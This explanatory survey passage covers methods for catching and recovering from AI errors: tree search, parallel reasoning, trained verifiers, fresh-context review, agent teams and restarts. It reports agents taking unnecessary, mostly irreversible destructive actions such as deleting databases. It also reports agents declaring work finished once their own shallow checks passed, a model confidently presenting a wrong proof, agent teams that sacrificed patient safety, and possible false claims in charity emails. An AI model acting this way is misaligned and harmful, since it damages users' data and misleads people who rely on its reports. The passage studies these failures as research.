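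In a Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one possible first step is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. Then 13 − 9 = 4, and 6 × 4 = 24. Another possible first step is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. These can't make 24, so the model should rate the position "impossible" and the software should drop it. When the model then works on another branch, the failed one is not in its context. A single chain of thought can also change direction, but the abandoned attempt stays in the context.

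According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), tree search clearly beat single chains and majority voting on the three tasks Yao and colleagues tried, but it used a lot of computation. Even in this small game, a search that proposes three options from each position and keeps the best three positions at each of three steps makes 21 proposals, plus the ratings, while a single chain takes three steps.

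The method also depends on the model's ratings being accurate. If the model wrongly rates the opening 10 − 4 "impossible", the search discards the solution that starts with it. The lookahead planning that kept agents out of traps in graph searches has the same weakness, because a model has to score the simulated outcomes.

### Parallel reasoning

More recent systems use models trained to reason along several paths and combine them. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *ParaThinker* that long single chains of reasoning suffer from "tunnel vision", meaning that poor early steps commit the model to a bad approach. They took wrong solutions to AIME problems written by a small reasoning model, kept up to the first 1,600 tokens of each, and had the model continue from there. The more of the wrong solution they kept, the less often the model reached the right answer.

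A longer opening is also more likely to contain the decisive mistake, so this doesn't show that the very first steps lock the model in. Voting among several chains overtook one long chain with the same total number of tokens, which is better evidence for parallel reasoning.

ParaThinker trains a model on sets of solutions sampled from a stronger one. Each path starts with a special marker, and the model can't see the other paths while writing it. The model then writes a summary that draws on all of them. With eight paths, accuracy rose by an average of 12.3% over a single chain of reasoning for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 7.5% for one with 7 billion. The gains over majority voting were smaller, at 4.3% and 2.0%. Because the paths run at the same time, the answer took only about 7% longer, but the model still had to write every path.

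A summary can combine proofs or programs, which a vote can't easily count. But it also brings failed attempts back into the context, which Cheng and colleagues found makes similar errors more likely in new answers. A combined answer could therefore lose some of the independence of separate paths. Wen and colleagues tested only small models, so the gain for larger models remains unclear.

Companies have disclosed some use of parallel reasoning. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, explores and combines several possible solutions before answering. In OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which are coding agents, a main agent can delegate work to subagents that run in parallel, each with its own conversation. The subagents usually build different parts of one program, so they don't provide several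 complete attempts to choose from.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding*, tested parallel subagents by having Codex build whole programs. On randomly chosen tasks, using subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as using a single agent. With the same budget as the subagents, a single agent did at least as well.

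### Choosing the best attempt

Several attempts are much more likely than one to include a success. If each attempt has a 60% chance of succeeding, five independent attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.4⁵). However, the user benefits only if there is a way to identify a successful one.

Judging a long agent run is difficult. Rahman and colleagues tested leading models as judges, and even the best located the first mistake in less than a third of failed software and terminal runs. Deciding whether a run had gone wrong at all was easier, but some judges flagged too many runs and others too few. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the faulty runs.

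The team then trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash received software and terminal runs with human-checked labels and explained why each step was right or wrong. The team kept only explanations that agreed with every label, which gave 2,416 usable runs, and trained Scout on 1,904 of them, starting with fine-tuning. Next came reinforcement learning, in which Scout judged the runs itself. For a run that contained mistakes, the reward was:

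reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of wrong steps caught) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

A verifier that accepts 90% of the correct steps, catches 60% of the wrong ones and gives the right verdict receives a reward of 0.678, while one that calls every step correct receives nothing. If the reward had averaged the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught instead of multiplying them, calling every step correct would have scored 0.5 on this part and been hard to beat, because most steps are correct.

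Scout scored several finished runs of each task by how likely they were to be correct, and the team kept the run with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 75.6 |
| One attempt by GPT-5.4 | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| One attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash chooses | 80.9 | 77.4 |
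| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Scout chooses | 90.2 | 78.0 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large in percentage points but amounts to seven or eight more tasks solved, because the test has 89 tasks. On SWE-bench, Scout's choices beat the best single agent by 1.2 points. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two gains to Scout's training, which included about three times as many terminal runs. Scout also had more runs per task to choose from on Terminal-Bench, about five compared with three on SWE-bench.

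These results show that a small trained verifier can choose between runs better than a much larger general model. The team suggests using a verifier to stop an agent as soon as it goes wrong, but Scout scored only finished runs, so the results don't show that telling an agent about its first mistake would help it recover.

### Tests, proof checkers and second opinions

A software test runs the program, so its result doesn't depend on whether a model finds the code convincing. But a test covers only the inputs someone chose, and an agent that writes its own tests may overlook the same case in the tests as in the code. In one of Lyu's runs, an agent rebuilding a compiler added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, which is how every import statement ends. The agent then ran 27 tests, but they all used one-line programs, so it didn't notice the problem.

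Lyu and colleagues also read 17 runs by single agents on hard tasks. Every agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many of the hidden tests still failed. The agents had a working copy of the program they were rebuilding. Adding a sentence that told GPT-5.6 Sol to start by exploring that program raised its average score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. Subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. The median gain was 1.3 points from the sentence and 4.9 from subagents, so a few large improvements account for much of the sentence's average gain. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol already worked longer before stopping and gained nothing from the sentence.

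A proof checker is stricter than a test. It is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the stated rules, so it rejects a wrong step even if the step sounds plausible. It would have rejected the incorrect proof that Claude Mythos Preview confidently presented for an unprovable inequality. However, it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, and most everyday questions have no formal statement.

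A second model can review almost anything, but it is less independent than it looks. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better when they treated the judges as independent, but not when they allowed for the judges' shared errors.

### A reviewer with a clean context

In *Self-Correction Bench*, models corrected an error more often when it appeared in a user's message than in their own answer. A model might therefore review its work better in a new session, where the work looks like somebody else's.

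Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 reviews its own work better in a fresh session. The model reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that it had written, in which 150 errors had been planted. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, one in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. The fresh session was reliably better than a second review in the original session, but its small lead over a single review there could be chance.

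The paper's first version also reported a clear lead over a single review, but that lead disappeared when Song averaged over several runs and excluded a run whose records could not be verified. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), which still cites the earlier figures, finds that further rounds of fresh review do not improve on the first. Even the fresh reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors.

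A clean context can also remove information the reviewer needs. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and wrote a conversation to go with each document. In one conversation, a developer asks for unanswered chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document says five minutes. Every reviewer started in a fresh session, and some also received the conversation, presented as their own earlier exchange. The table shows the percentage of defects the reviewers found.

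| Defect | With the conversation | Document only |
|---|---|---|
| The document omits an agreed decision | 94.8 | 62.4 |
| The document contradicts an agreement recorded only in the conversation | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| The document is wrong on its own terms | 87.5 | 88.4 |

The 0.2% is unsurprising because Farrag had discarded any contradictions that a reader could spot without the conversation. The last row is more informative because it shows that the conversation hardly affected the model's ability to find visible defects. But these conversations recorded agreements, not failed attempts or arguments for the defects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning that produced a mistake would mislead a reviewer.

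More elaborate review did not help either. Farrag compared one reviewer with a five-stage procedure from Google that uses several fresh agents. Without seeing the conversation, the single reviewer found 50.4% of all defects in about 1.8 minutes, and the five-stage procedure found 44.9% in about 9 minutes.

### Agents that review one another

Agents in a team can criticise one another's work, but each may see only part of it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

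In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. Adding reviews by other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to attempt a fix when they did. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. However, the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On a second task, recommending news articles,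 the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole program and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. Critique seems to have failed partly because nobody was assigned to check the combined result. This is indirect evidence about persistent errors, since a team that gives up safety for lower cost has made a poor choice rather than a factual mistake.

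Lyu and colleagues found a similar gap in ordinary programming. In one run, subagents each wrote a library for a programming language, but none of them built the connection to the core program that two of the libraries needed. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, the subagents' code failed 69 because of that missing connection.

Discussion can also reinforce an error that most of the agents already share. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof that a majority vote among models with highly correlated errors can systematically lock in a wrong answer. In Claude Plays Pokémon, the critic agreed with Claude's mistaken belief that it had crossed Mt. Moon, so the second opinion added little.

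### Starting again from the best result

A fresh start can keep the useful work and discard the history behind it. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly improve a program for a coding contest, with another program scoring each version. After 30 proposals, progress had stalled. The team then either let the agents continue or gave new agents only the best version so far, allowing 30 more proposals per agent in both cases.

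| Agents | Gain if they continued | Cost | Gain after a restart | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four working separately | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Four sharing their versions | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

The restarts used less compute because the model had less text to read at each step. They also led to bolder changes. Before a team's first restart, its typical edit had shrunk from about 150 lines to 30, and its reasoning had shrunk from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. The agents had apparently settled into refining the same approach.

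The experiment had only three runs of each kind, and the gains from restarting varied widely. A restart removes successful attempts as well as failures and shortens the context, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from removing the earlier mistakes. The method also needs a reliable score, or the new agents may start from the wrong version.

Lyu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from fresh sessions on programs that agents had already worked on for 8 to 12 hours. Fresh sessions were ahead of resumed ones after the first hour in all six comparisons, but ended clearly ahead in only one. In that case, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed only the same tests. The fresh agents read the notes and the manual, tried a wider range of features, and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an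 hour.

If there is no good intermediate result to return to, a restart also discards whatever the agent did correctly. Suppose a new attempt takes 100 steps and succeeds half the time, so reaching a success takes 200 steps on average. Suppose also that an agent that has made a mistake has a 20% chance of succeeding if it continues. Continuing then avoids those 200 steps one time in five, which saves an average of 40 steps, so the agent should restart if the current attempt has more than 40 steps left. This assumes that the agent can recognise success and that new attempts don't repeat the mistake.

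### Actions that cannot be undone

Voting, choosing and restarting all depend on failed attempts doing no lasting harm. A verifier that picks the best finished run can't reverse any damage the others did. In their safety audit, Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions, such as overwriting files and deleting databases. All were unnecessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible.

The verifier may not recognise the damage either. The human-checked labels marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct, because they record whether a step leads away from solving the task. A verifier trained on such labels, as Scout was, could learn to accept a harmful step that doesn't stop the agent from succeeding.

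Agents can avoid some of this harm by working on separate copies of the files, but that doesn't help with actions that affect other people. If the agents in the AI Village had made eight attempts at their charity campaign, charities would have received eight sets of emails, including any false claims in the seven attempts that the software later rejected. Actions like these have to be checked before the agent takes them.
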